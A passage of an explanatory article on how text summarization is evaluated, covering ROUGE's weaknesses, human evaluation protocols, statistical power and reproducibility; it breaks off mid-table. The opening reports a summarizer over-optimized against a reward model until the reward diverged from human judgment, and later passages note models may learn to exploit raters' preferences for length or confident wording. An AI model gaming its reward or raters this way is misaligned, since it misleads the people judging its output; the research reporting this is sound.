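The reward model also became unreliable under heavy optimization. During reinforcement learning, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to how far the summarizer's word probabilities had moved from their starting values. Varying this penalty let them control how strongly the summarizer was optimized for the reward. With light optimization, labelers liked the summaries more. As optimization continued, the reward model predicted further improvement while the labelers' preference fell,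 and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's judgments. This experiment used an early version of the reward model, but the researchers note that the same thing happens with ROUGE. Any imperfect measure of quality, including one built from human judgments, may fail in this way if a system is optimized for it strongly enough.

The study also has some of the most direct evidence that scores once tracked quality but no longer do. When labelers compared summaries from the models that had learned by imitation, ROUGE matched their choice about 57% of the time. For summaries from the human feedback model, the match fell to about 50%, which is chance. One possible reason is that these summaries were closer to one another in quality, which makes any metric look worse. But the differences were still detectable, since the reward models matched people's choices 62% of the time.

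Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit over CNN/Daily Mail partly because simple copying does so well on the news articles. Their labelers preferred Lead-3 to the CNN/Daily Mail references, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked. A system could therefore climb from the bottom of the table to the top by becoming more like references that labelers liked less than Lead-3.

### When the lower score won

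In 2022, general-purpose language models provided a much harder test of ROUGE. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three systems:

- BRIO, in one version trained on CNN/Daily Mail and another trained on XSum
- T0, a model that follows written instructions and had trained on many tasks, including both of these datasets
- a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, but not, as far as the researchers knew, on the standard summarization datasets

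GPT-3's training data might have included the benchmark articles, so the researchers collected 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC, all published between March and June 2022. They prompted GPT-3 to summarize each CNN article in three sentences and each BBC article in one, to match the style of the two benchmarks.

XSum articles lack their opening sentence, so the XSum version of BRIO had never learned to summarize a complete article. For around 30% of the BBC articles, it produced obvious failures, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". The researchers also helped BRIO by replacing these with one of its other drafts or, if none was better, by deleting the article's first sentence and trying again.

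The researchers recruited 60 people for each set of articles through the website Prolific, from the United States for CNN and the United Kingdom for the BBC. Each person read five articles, and three people judged each article. For each one, participants saw all three summaries and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The researchers deliberately did not define quality and asked people to choose what they would like to see when browsing the web.

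The table shows how often a majority picked each system. It also gives ROUGE-L scores, which the researchers computed on 500 older articles from each benchmark's test set.

| | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN: best | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| CNN: worst | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| CNN: ROUGE-L | 31.44 | 28.46 | 24.71 |
| BBC: best | 20% | 30% | 57% |
| BBC: worst | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| BBC (XSum): ROUGE-L | 41.04 | 35.84 | 20.60 |

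Readers ranked GPT-3 first on both benchmarks, but its ROUGE scores were the lowest. The paper reports an average deficit of 7 ROUGE-L points, which is about the gap between GPT-3 and BRIO on CNN, but the gap was 11 points on the *Daily Mail* and 20 on XSum. GPT-3 also scored below the figures that earlier papers had reported for Lead-3, and below BRIO on METEOR, BERTScore and QAEval. No reference-free metric matched the human ranking on both benchmarks, and some of these metrics had learned from the references during training.

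### Why a large gap had seemed safe

Before this study, a researcher could reasonably have trusted a seven-point gap in ROUGE. The metric was unreliable for systems with similar scores, but Deutsch and colleagues had found that most of its agreement with human judgments came from pairs of systems whose scores were far apart.

However, nearly all of those systems had learned from the same CNN/Daily Mail references. They had picked up the references' length, choice of detail and clipped style, so they all gained about the same number of points from this resemblance. The remaining differences in score could then reflect how well each system summarized. Suppose the resemblance is worth ten points to every system trained on the references but only two to a system that wasn't. That system would have to be eight points better in other respects to tie. This error is the same for every article, so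 a larger test set doesn't reduce it.

Results on Newsroom, the fourth benchmark in the study, support this explanation. T0 had trained on the other three benchmarks and outscored GPT-3 on them, but it had not trained on Newsroom, where GPT-3 scored slightly higher, with 22.18 ROUGE-L points to T0's 21.41. PEGASUS, which had trained on Newsroom, scored 35.68.

The BBC results contain a second reversal, between BRIO and T0. BRIO scored five points higher on ROUGE-L, but readers picked it as the worst almost twice as often as T0. They often complained that BRIO's summaries were misleading or wrong. XSum's references are mostly unfaithful, so a system that learns to imitate them also learns to add unsupported details. In this case, getting closer to the references probably made the summaries worse. T0 also trained on XSum, but Goyal and colleagues suggest that its other training tasks offset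 the bad examples.

The study's judges did not read the summaries that received the ROUGE scores. They compared summaries of new articles, while the scores came from summaries of older ones. The same systems wrote both sets, however, and the researchers saw no difference in how well GPT-3 handled the older articles. Length may also have helped GPT-3. Its CNN summaries averaged about 68 words, compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0, and *DecipherPref* (2023) found that people tend to favor longer news summaries. The judges also often disagreed. They unanimously picked GPT-3 as best on fewer than 30% of the articles, and more than 60% of the CNN articles had at least one vote for BRIO as best. The study therefore doesn't establish how much better GPT-3 was, but the ROUGE scores had clearly ranked it below systems that people liked less.

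Goyal and colleagues think a system trained on a large collection of high-quality summaries might well beat GPT-3, so they don't conclude that training on examples was a mistake. But they doubt the value of further gains on references that weren't written for summarization research.

### Did the scores misdirect research?

Whether the pursuit of ROUGE misdirected the field depends partly on what researchers gained from it. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) examined papers that introduced new summarization models at the field's main conferences in 2021. All of them used ROUGE, and 69% used no other automatic metric. It describes an "incentive mismatch" between evaluating well and publishing new models. Careful evaluation takes time and may expose a system's faults, while reviewers may hesitate to accept a paper that omits the standard benchmarks, even if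 they know those benchmarks are flawed.

They also examined 66 papers from 2021 on text generation in general, including translation. About 73% included a human evaluation, but only 29% discussed the limitations of their method and 23% analyzed its errors. About half claimed in the abstract to have improved overall quality when they had measured something else. Only two papers released their system's outputs on the test set, which other researchers would have needed to check the claims with a better metric.

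This pressure can affect even careful researchers. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that summaries from their ROUGE-only model were hard to read and that ROUGE should not be the only thing to optimize. Yet their abstract gives that model's score of 41.16, and the next sentence says that "our model" writes better summaries according to human evaluation, which was true only of the version that scored 39.87.

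Still, this period was productive. In 2017, See and colleagues' system could not beat Lead-3 on ROUGE. By 2022, readers rated BRIO's summary best, or tied for best, for 36% of CNN articles in a comparison that included GPT-3. A free and instant score made such work possible for small teams. Stiennon and colleagues' alternative took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and training their larger model took about 320 GPU-days. Researchers also studied ROUGE's blind spots during the race for higher scores, as Maynez and colleagues did in their 2020 study of faithfulness.

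The evidence therefore supports a limited version of Retkowski's charge. Pursuing higher ROUGE scores encouraged researchers to imitate two sets of flawed references, and on XSum this probably made summaries less faithful. It's much harder to show that the field would have progressed faster without the leaderboard, because nobody can observe what the same researchers would have done instead.

### How papers report results now

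Gehrmann and colleagues recommended retiring CNN/Daily Mail and making it normal to leave out ROUGE. By 2025 this had only partly happened. *References Matter* surveyed recent conference papers on summarization and found ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore in 44%. The 2021 figure of 100% for ROUGE covered only papers with new models, so the real decline in its use may be smaller than it looks.

The biggest change is the arrival of LLM judges, large language models that rate or rank summaries when prompted. *Summarizing Speech* reports that they appeared in research on summarizing speech in 2023 and became the second most used metric there by 2025. About two-thirds of the uses of LLM judges that *References Matter* found involved no reference summary, so flaws in old references don't directly affect those scores.

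Human evaluation has not kept pace with research on generating longer texts, of which summarization is only a part. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reports that such research rose from around 30% of papers to 50% in 2025, while papers with human evaluation stayed at around 20% of the total. If all the papers with human evaluation were about longer texts, the share of longer-text papers that included it fell from about two-thirds to two-fifths. Half of the papers that the researchers examined by hand used LLM judges. The share that had both people and an LLM judge rate the same qualities, which makes it possible to check the judge, rose from 4% at one major conference in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then dropped to 12% in 2025.

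## How human evaluation protocols work

Papers that report a human evaluation may have given people very different tasks. Steen and Markert surveyed 105 papers on new summarizers and found 95 studies in the 58 papers that included a new human comparison. In 43 of these studies, annotators rated summaries on a scale, and in 32 they ranked summaries or chose between them. Two other methods, checking for content units and marking errors, take more preparation or closer reading but give more specific results.

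### Ratings on a scale

In a rating study, the annotator reads an article and a summary and gives the summary a score for each quality. For SummEval, Fabbri and Kryściński showed each judge an article with five summaries at a time, always including the reference so that the different groups of summaries had a common point of comparison. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowd workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, had at least 10,000 approved tasks and earned about $12 an hour. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarization, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it.

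The experts' and crowd workers' average scores for the summaries were almost uncorrelated. Three summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover show how the groups differed. Each cell gives the experts' average followed by the crowd workers'.

| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
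| Factual errors and unclear pronouns | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 4.0 |
| Accurate but repetitive | 3.3 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.2 |

One summary said that the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". The experts lowered its fluency score for the repetition but gave it 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it middling scores on all four dimensions. Fabbri and Kryściński suspect that the crowd workers formed one overall impression and let it influence all four ratings. A rating scale makes this easy because annotators don't have to justify a number by pointing to anything in the text.

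Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts at first. The experts then reviewed the scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, and their alpha rose to 0.71. They could see one another's scores during this review, so the increase probably reflects some deference as well as corrected mistakes. Even after the second round, they disagreed most about coherence and relevance.

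Researchers still use much the same procedure. For *LOOMSUM* (2026), a study of summarizing long documents that contain tables, three annotators rated summaries without seeing the reference or the system's name. On the quality they agreed on most, all three gave the same rating 74.8% of the time and were within one point of each other 80.6% of the time. Their ratings differed by two or more points on about a fifth of the summaries and by exactly one point on only about 6%. This suggests that the annotators sometimes understood the question differently, or that one noticed a problem the others missed. They discussed the most extreme cases and settled on a consensus rating, but the researchers calculated agreement from the original ratings, which avoids the difficulty with SummEval's 0.71.

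### Preferences and rankings

Annotators can instead compare summaries of the same article by choosing the better of two, picking the best and worst of several, or ranking them all. This removes differences in how generously people use a scale. Researchers commonly score best-and-worst choices by subtracting the share of times a system was worst from the share of times it was best. For example, a system that annotators pick as best for 40% of articles and worst for 15% scores 0.25.

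Steen and Markert compared rankings with ratings on a seven-point scale for coherence and repetitiveness. Ranking was better for coherence, with an alpha of 0.43 compared with 0.22 for ratings, and annotators needed less time to produce a reliable order of systems. For repetitiveness, ratings had the higher alpha, at 0.27 compared with 0.18. Most of the summaries had no repetition, so annotators using the scale could give them all a 7. Those who had to rank them without ties were probably making arbitrary choices, and some complained that the summaries were hard to rank.

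Preferences also don't show how large a difference is or what caused it. A system that is slightly better on every article can get the same result as one that is far better, and the winner of a comparison between two bad summaries may still be unusable. The number of pairs per article also grows quickly, from 10 with five systems to 66 with twelve.

Agreement on preferences varies widely. Alpha was 0.07 when Zhang and colleagues compared a model with freelance writers, while *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports 0.784 for a comparison of first drafts with revised versions. The *LLM-ReSum* evaluators had to reach good agreement on practice tasks before they started, and they judged separate qualities instead of giving one overall preference. The training and narrower questions may have helped. But people also agree more easily when one summary is plainly better, so the gap doesn't show how much the protocol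 contributed.

### From the Pyramid to single facts

Checking whether a summary contains a content unit is a much narrower task than DUC's judges had, which was to estimate how much of the unit the summary covers. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, cite a finding that judges who repeated such estimates agreed with their own earlier answers only 82% of the time. They also objected to DUC's reliance on a single human summary. Under DUC's method, a human summary could score as low as 0.1, while a machine summary could score 0.5.

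The Pyramid method uses several human summaries and counts how many of them contain each fact. In one example, four people summarized news about the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. All four said that two Libyans had been accused, so this fact has a weight of 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so that fact has a weight of 3. The facts form a pyramid when stacked by weight, because few appear in every summary and many appear in only one.

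A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible with the same number of units. Suppose a pyramid has two units of weight 4, three of weight 3 and many lighter ones. A summary with four units, weighing 4, 3, 3 and 1, has a total of 11. The four heaviest units total 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14, so the score is 11/14, or 0.79. Two summaries with different content can both get a perfect score, which suits a task with many good answers.

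Nenkova and Passonneau independently annotated one set of four summaries and reached an alpha of 0.81. The number of human summaries needed to build a pyramid is a bigger problem. With only one, a summary's score could change by as much as 0.5 depending on who had written the human summary, and they concluded that stable scores required at least five. Five would cost $20 per article at the $4 per summary that Zhang and colleagues' freelance writers earned, before any system had been evaluated. Nenkova and Passonneau's tests used summaries that each covered several articles, so the number needed might differ for single documents.

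*Revisiting the Gold Standard* adapts the idea to benchmarks with one reference per article. It introduces Atomic Content Units, each a single fact from the reference plus the minimum context needed to understand it. The researchers wrote the units. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test read a system's summary and marked each unit as present or absent, with the reference on screen for context. Because there is only one reference, all the units count equally.

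Suppose the reference is "The court rejected the company's appeal on Monday. The company must pay a $2 million fine." A researcher might divide it into five units:

1. The court rejected an appeal.
2. The appeal was the company's.
3. The rejection was on Monday.
4. The company must pay a fine.
5. The fine is $2 million.

The short summary "Judges dismissed the company's appeal, so it must pay a fine" contains units 1, 2 and 4, so it scores 3/5, or 0.6. A longer summary reads: "On Monday, after a hearing that lasted most of the morning and drew a crowd of reporters, the court rejected the company's appeal, which means that the company must pay a fine." It also contains unit 3, so it scores 0.8, although much of it is padding.

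To allow for length, the researchers multiply the score by a penalty:

normalized score = score × exp( min(0, (1 − summary length / reference length) / α) )

Lengths are in words, and α (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) controls the strength of the penalty. A summary no longer than the reference is not penalized. The reference here has 16 words, the short summary 11 and the long one 32. With α set to 2 for illustration, the long summary's penalty is exp(−0.5), or 0.61, which lowers its score to 0.49. The short summary keeps its 0.6 and so scores higher. If α were above about 3.5, the long summary would score higher instead. The researchers set α so that the normalized scores no longer correlated with length in their data.

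Two of the systems they tested, GSum and GLOBAL, have almost the same ROUGE-1 score, but GSum's summaries average 78 words and GLOBAL's 56. GSum leads by 8 points (out of 100) on the plain content-unit score, but by less than 1 point when the score is normalized for length. Whether the extra content is worth the extra reading depends on the user, and the researchers recommend treating length as a separate quality.

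Their benchmark, RoSE, has about 22,000 summary-level annotations of output from 28 systems. The systems summarized news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum and chat conversations from SamSum. The researchers wrote about 21,800 units for 2,500 references, and their in-house work took more than 150 hours, or a little under four minutes per reference if all of it went into writing units. They can reuse the units for any later system, though crowd workers still have to check each new summary.

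Alpha was 0.75 for individual units and 0.76 for the resulting summary scores, compared with 0.66 for Bhandari and colleagues' similar data and 0.49 for SummEval's crowd workers. A yes-or-no question about one fact is easier to answer consistently than a request for a rating. But part of the improvement comes from the fact that annotators no longer face the difficult question of what is important, because whoever wrote the reference has already decided it. The score also ignores invented facts, except when they make the summary too long.

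### The same summaries under four protocols

To see how much the choice of protocol matters, the researchers behind *Revisiting the Gold Standard* evaluated twelve systems' summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles in four ways. Besides content units, they had workers from the same pool rate summaries from 1 to 5 under three sets of instructions:

- without the article, according to how much the worker liked the summary
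- with the article, according to how well the summary covered its important content
- with the reference, according to how similar the two were in content

Raters ranked the systems almost identically with and without the article (Pearson correlation 0.93). Both sets of ratings were higher for longer summaries (correlations with length of 0.88 and 0.83). The normalized content-unit scores agreed fairly well with the ratings of similarity to the reference (0.76) but not with the ratings that used the article (−0.09). With only twelve systems, the true value of that last correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, but this range excludes the close agreement expected if both protocols measured the selection of important content.

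A separate comparison of four systems included GPT-3 and T0. The content-unit scores here have no length penalty.

| Summaries | Without the article | With the article | Similarity to reference | Content units | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.27 | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.37 | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.43 | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.30 | 61.6 |
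| References | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – | 54.9 |

GPT-3's summaries rank first when people rate them directly and last when people compare them with the reference summary. The researchers suspect that annotators have general preferences that affect their ratings regardless of the article, and they warn that models trained on human feedback may learn to satisfy those preferences. In a small check of four annotators, each person's ratings with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own ratings without it, but at only 0.19 with the other annotators' ratings.

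This concern is real, but good annotators would also produce some correlation between the two kinds of rating, because a summary that seems clear and informative on its own often is, and a longer one usually does cover more of the article. Protocols that use references have the opposite problem, because they penalize GPT-3 for differing from references that the same pool of workers rated lower than any system's summaries.

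The comparison also shows that a protocol with lower agreement between annotators can be more useful. Alpha was only 0.22 for ratings made with the article, far below the figure for content units, yet those ratings had more power to distinguish between systems. Content units are better for checking whether a system conveys a specified set of facts, but they can't show whether those were the right facts.

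### Marking errors in the text

Another approach is to look for what is wrong. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, developed a protocol called PolyTope, based on a framework for describing faults in writing and translation. The annotator sees the article and a summary side by side, selects each faulty passage and assigns it one of eight types:

- addition of unnecessary material from the source
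- omission of a key point
- misrepresentation of something in the source
- invention of something that is false and not in the source
- reversal of positive and negative
- wrong word order
- wrong word form
- repetition

The annotator also labels the part of the sentence affected, such as the subject or a place name. Software looks up the severity of that combination of labels, so annotators don't have to judge how bad an error is. A critical error carries ten times the penalty of a minor one, and a major error carries five times. The score is 100 minus the total penalty as a percentage of the summary's word count. The published scores are consistent with penalties of 5 for a critical error, 2.5 for a major one and 0.5 for a minor one.

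One of the paper's examples is an article about two French tourists who tried to set fire to a quokka, a small Australian marsupial. A system's summary said that "detectives" had allegedly done it. The summary also repeated a sentence, left out the subject of another, and never mentioned that the men had been charged. The three critical errors and one major error carry a total penalty of 17.5 in a summary of 72 words, which gives a score of 75.7. That seems high for a summary that accuses the police of the crime, and a developer can learn far more from the list of errors than from the score.

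The other summary of this article shows how the method can fail. The annotators listed one addition and one omission, and the summary scored 89.3. They missed that it gives the men's court date as April 3, while the article gives April 17. Under the paper's rules, a misrepresented date is a critical error, and counting it would have lowered the score by about 7 points.

A trained annotator needed 2.5 to 4 minutes per summary, most of it spent reading. At that rate, the full study of 150 CNN/Daily Mail articles and ten systems would take 60 to 100 hours. On 20 documents, annotators' scores correlated at 0.86, though annotators can reach similar scores without marking the same errors. The table gives the number of errors of four types in each system's 150 summaries.

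| System | ROUGE-1 | Addition | Omission | Misrepresentation | Repetition | PolyTope score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 43.28 | 135 | 115 | 2 | 2 | 89.37 |
| BertSumExt (extractive) | 42.69 | 160 | 185 | 0 | 9 | 86.03 |
| Lead-3 | 41.63 | 329 | 196 | 0 | 17 | 81.96 |
| Bottom-Up | 41.19 | 207 | 287 | 68 | 6 | 67.99 |
| See and colleagues | 39.90 | 143 | 256 | 16 | 11 | 77.80 |

Bottom-Up first selects words from the article and then writes a summary using them. It scores higher on ROUGE than See and colleagues' system, but it misrepresented the source four times as often. Lead-3, which copies text from the article, never misrepresented it, and its main fault was including too much. An average rating would have hidden these differences.

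The reference summaries scored 96.4, higher than any system, with no fluency errors. This seems to contradict Fabbri and Kryściński, whose experts gave CNN/Daily Mail references only 3.26 out of 5 for coherence, and the comparison of four protocols, whose workers rated the references last. This is partly because none of PolyTope's eight error types covers coherence, so a set of disconnected bullet points can receive a perfect score. The references may also have influenced what counted as an omission. In the quokka example, both whole sentences listed as missing are almost word for word from the reference. If annotators generally treated the reference as a list of key points, it could never lose marks for omitting one.

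Error marking has since spread to other kinds of generated text. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three annotators marked errors in text that systems had written from structured data. Their agreement (alpha) was only 0.37 on individual words or parts of words, but 0.81 on the number of factual errors per system. They often disagreed about exactly which words were wrong but still agreed about which systems made more mistakes.

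### How to assign annotators

In their survey, Steen and Markert found that studies usually had several people judge each summary. For comparing systems, they advise collecting only one judgment per summary and spreading the judgments over more articles.

For a fixed number of judgments, a study can estimate a system's average score more precisely by including more articles than by collecting more judgments of each summary. Suppose a study has D articles and k judgments of each summary. If v is the variance in a system's true quality across articles, and e is the variance due to annotators' random errors, then in a simplified model the variance of the system's average score is roughly v/D + e/(D × k). With 300 judgments per system, D × k is always 300, so the second term doesn't change. The first term is a third as large with 300 articles and one judgment each as with 100 articles and three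 judgments each. If v and e are both 1, using 300 articles instead of 100 lowers the standard error from 0.115 to 0.082.

Steen and Markert confirmed this by drawing smaller samples from their own data. Samples with one judgment per summary matched the full study's scores at least as well as those with repeated judgments, and usually better. Repeated judgments are still useful for measuring agreement or for getting a reliable score for each summary, for example to test a metric at summary level.

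The total number of annotators also matters. A paper that reports 100 articles and three judgments per summary could have used anywhere from three to 300 annotators. If one of only three annotators likes system A's style, that preference affects 100 judgments. A standard t-test treats these as 100 independent pieces of evidence that A is better.

To measure the damage, Steen and Markert simulated ratings of systems that were equally good, using the variation between annotators and articles in their real data. A test at the usual 5% level should find a false difference in 5% of trials. When three annotators judged everything, it found one in about 40%. They recommend one of two remedies. Researchers can give each group of annotators its own block of articles, average the scores within each block and compare the averages, which are independent. Or they can fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates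 the effect of each source of variation:

log-odds that a rating is c or lower = threshold for c − (system + annotator + article)

The annotator term accounts for people who are harsh in general and people who favor a particular system, so the system term reflects only the differences that remain. None of the 58 papers had used such a model, as far as Steen and Markert could tell, and 47 of the 95 studies had no significance test.

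### How small a difference a study can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a simple comparison of two systems on the same n articles, the smallest difference that a study can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, across articles, of the difference between the two systems' scores. Halving the detectable difference therefore takes four times as many articles. If s is 0.25 on the content-unit scale, a study can detect a difference of 0.14 with 25 articles, 0.07 with 100 and 0.03 with 500.

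BRIO beats BART by 0.05 on RoSE's content units, so in this example a study of 100 articles would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. In Steen and Markert's survey of 95 studies, only 18 used 100 or more articles, and 51 used fewer than 35.

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* estimates statistical power from RoSE's annotations, grouping pairs of systems by the difference in their ROUGE-1 recall. With 50 to 100 articles, a study reached 80% power only if the systems were more than 5 points apart. For systems 1 to 2 points apart, power was about 20% with 100 articles and 50% with 500. These estimates assume that systems with different ROUGE scores really differ in quality. Some close pairs may not, in which case the power to detect real differences would be higher than estimated. Even so, a typical human evaluation was clearly too small to confirm the gains papers reported.

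### What happens when researchers repeat a study

To repeat an evaluation, researchers need to know how the original worked. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, found that only 13% of the papers they considered had sufficiently low barriers to reproduction. Reporting is still poor. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* checked 284 papers on generating longer texts, 26 of them on summarization, for 20 details about their human evaluation. The median paper gave seven. About half described the instructions to annotators, 23% didn't say how many annotators there were, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size. The researchers counted any mention of a detail, however vague, so these figures, if anything, overstate how well the papers reported their evaluations.

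*The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) reports results for six experiments that could be repeated. Two laboratories tried to reproduce each one, and no attempt ranked the systems in the same order as the original on every quality.

One of the six came from *Other Roles Matter!* (2022), which introduced a method for summarizing Chinese customer-service conversations. Three annotators had rated four systems from 0 to 2 on three qualities. Two repeats produced similar scores, typically within 10% of one another, but the systems scored so closely that small changes altered their ranking. When annotators rated the fluency of the agent-side summaries, the scores from one repeat had a correlation of −0.73 with the original scores, and those from the other had a correlation of 0.995. Even the team that obtained the 0.995 correlation could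 not confirm that the new method improved fluency overall.

An experiment on text written from sports statistics had the opposite outcome. Annotators counted how many facts in each text contradicted the data. The human-written texts averaged 0.07 contradictions in the original experiment, and 1.53 and 0.66 in the two repeats. But the systems' scores in the repeats correlated with the original ones at 0.96 and 0.89. The annotators had very different ideas of what counted as a contradiction, but they applied them to every system. A repeat can therefore reproduce either the scores or the ranking of systems without reproducing the other.

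*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) added two experiments on summarization. In one, seven annotators picked the best and worst of four summaries, three by systems that summarize in another language and one by a person. All four ranked in the same order in the repeat as in the original, and no score differed by more than 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the other, four annotators chose between two extractive summarizers of long documents, MemSum and NeuSum. The original average ranks were 1.38 for MemSum and 1.57 for NeuSum, where lower is better. The order was the same in one repeat (1.27 and 1.33) and reversed in the other (1.49 and 1.46). A reversal isn't surprising with about 65 comparisons and such a small gap.

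Across the experiments from 2023 to 2025, scores tended to vary less when a study used more annotators and gave them three or fewer possible answers. Comparisons between summaries varied by 16% on average, and ratings of single summaries by 23%. The two least repeatable results both came from asking people to count things. These patterns come from only 26 sets of results, and the studies differed in many ways at once, so they don't prove that any one design choice makes an evaluation repeatable. They do suggest that annotators who look for errors should mark each one in the text instead of only reporting a total, so that other researchers can see where annotators disagreed.

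## What human evaluation needs to capture

Two human evaluations of summaries reached opposite conclusions. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) found that people preferred language models' summaries to human-written ones in all five kinds of summarization tested, and concluded that most conventional research in the field was no longer necessary. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu et al., 2026) tested much stronger models, but people ranked human summaries above the models' in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

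| | Pu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.5 |
| Material | News articles, groups of news articles, conversations, computer code, news summarized in another language | Chinese novels, research papers, groups of news articles, recorded talks, EU laws |
| Items judged | 50 for each kind | 1,820 in all |
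| Annotators | 2 graduate students for each kind | 3 crowd workers for each item, from a pool of 167 |
| Task | Pick the better of two summaries overall | Give four ratings from 1 to 5, then rank all six summaries |

In the 2026 study, raters scored summaries on informativeness (whether the summary captures the key information), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries on coherence. These gaps are modest despite the high win rates.

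### Why the two studies disagree

Progress in AI can't explain the disagreement, because better models should have done better in the later study. Liu and colleagues suggest that when evaluators give a single overall preference, as they did for Pu and colleagues, they can overlook thin content if the writing is smooth. But Liu and colleagues' own win rates of 66% to 90% also come from a single overall ranking, so this method doesn't always favor the models.

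The order of the tasks may matter, since their annotators ranked the summaries only after rating all four qualities. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group check language models' answers for particular errors and also score them overall, while another group gave only overall scores. The first group's overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for errors changes what people value, although some of the stronger correlation may arise because the same people made both judgments.

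The choice of annotators may matter too. Liu and colleagues admitted only crowd workers whose ratings of 20 sample items matched a subject expert's, and 167 of 787 candidates passed. If the experts cared more about content than style, those who passed would tend to share that preference. The screening also helps explain the study's unusually high agreement, with an alpha of at least 0.70 on every quality.

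The human summaries also differed. Pu and colleagues collected new *Daily Mail* stories the same way the old benchmark did, using the website's bullet points as references. They counted 13 sentences with unsupported or incorrect content in the 50 human summaries of single news articles, compared with 8 in GPT-4's. For groups of articles, they counted 62 in the human summaries and 5 in GPT-4's, and 73% of the human cases added information that wasn't in the sources.

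Liu and colleagues commissioned 120 new summaries, and the results suggest that such differences matter. The 81 crowd workers who wrote them followed the same instructions as the models and had up to two hours per summary. With these summaries, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew by 0.03 to 0.09 points. The result for the novels is puzzling, though, because some of them may run to more than 100,000 Chinese characters, more than most people could read in two hours.

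Finally, the documents in the 2026 study were mostly longer and more specialized than news articles. With language models as judges, the human lead on informativeness rose from 0.18 points for the shortest third of the research papers to 0.54 for the longest third, so it might be smaller still for a typical news article. Only the novels, research papers and laws involve a single written source, so part of the study lies outside single-document summarization.

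The differences in documents and human summaries are the most likely causes, but both changed at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Neither study compared a current model with a skilled writer who had an hour to summarize one news article. Stronger models have appeared since Liu and colleagues ran their tests in spring 2026, so the human lead may have shrunk.

Human-written summaries won even more often, 70% to 95% of the time, when the five models served as judges and none voted on its own summaries. The models were given nearly the same instructions as the annotators, so this result supports the ranking under those criteria but can't show that the criteria were the right ones.

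### Content, fluency and confidence

On a smaller set of 120 documents, Liu and colleagues calculated a separate win rate for each quality. Human summaries won 71% of comparisons on informativeness and 68% on faithfulness, but only 49% on conciseness and 42% on coherence. A team that saw only an overall result wouldn't know whether its model needed better content or better prose. The win rates changed little when the researchers varied the models' instructions. For example, having each model check and revise its draft lowered the human win rate on faithfulness only to 64%.

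An overall vote can also look more decisive than it is. In *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024), language models' summaries of research papers won 83% of the votes for best summary. But voters chose from one human summary and two from models, so random voting would have given the models 67%. The researchers decline to claim that the models' summaries are superior.

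Human evaluation needs to measure length separately because people tend to rate longer summaries higher, as *Revisiting the Gold Standard* found. This preference doesn't explain why human summaries scored higher than the models' in the 2026 study, since the human summaries were shorter relative to the source.

Annotators who are asked about each quality of a text separately may still not judge each one independently. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some answers that a model had written for a different request. The annotators rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual. Whether a statement is true doesn't depend on what the user asked.

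Confident wording had a more worrying effect. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write cautiously or with authority, and did not tell the crowd workers who checked the answers. The researchers then checked a subset themselves. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found an error. In a summarization task, statements that conflict with the request include those that misrepresent the article, so the column for these statements is close to a test of faithfulness.

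| Instruction to the model | False statements: crowd workers | False statements: researchers | Conflicts with the request: crowd workers | Conflicts with the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
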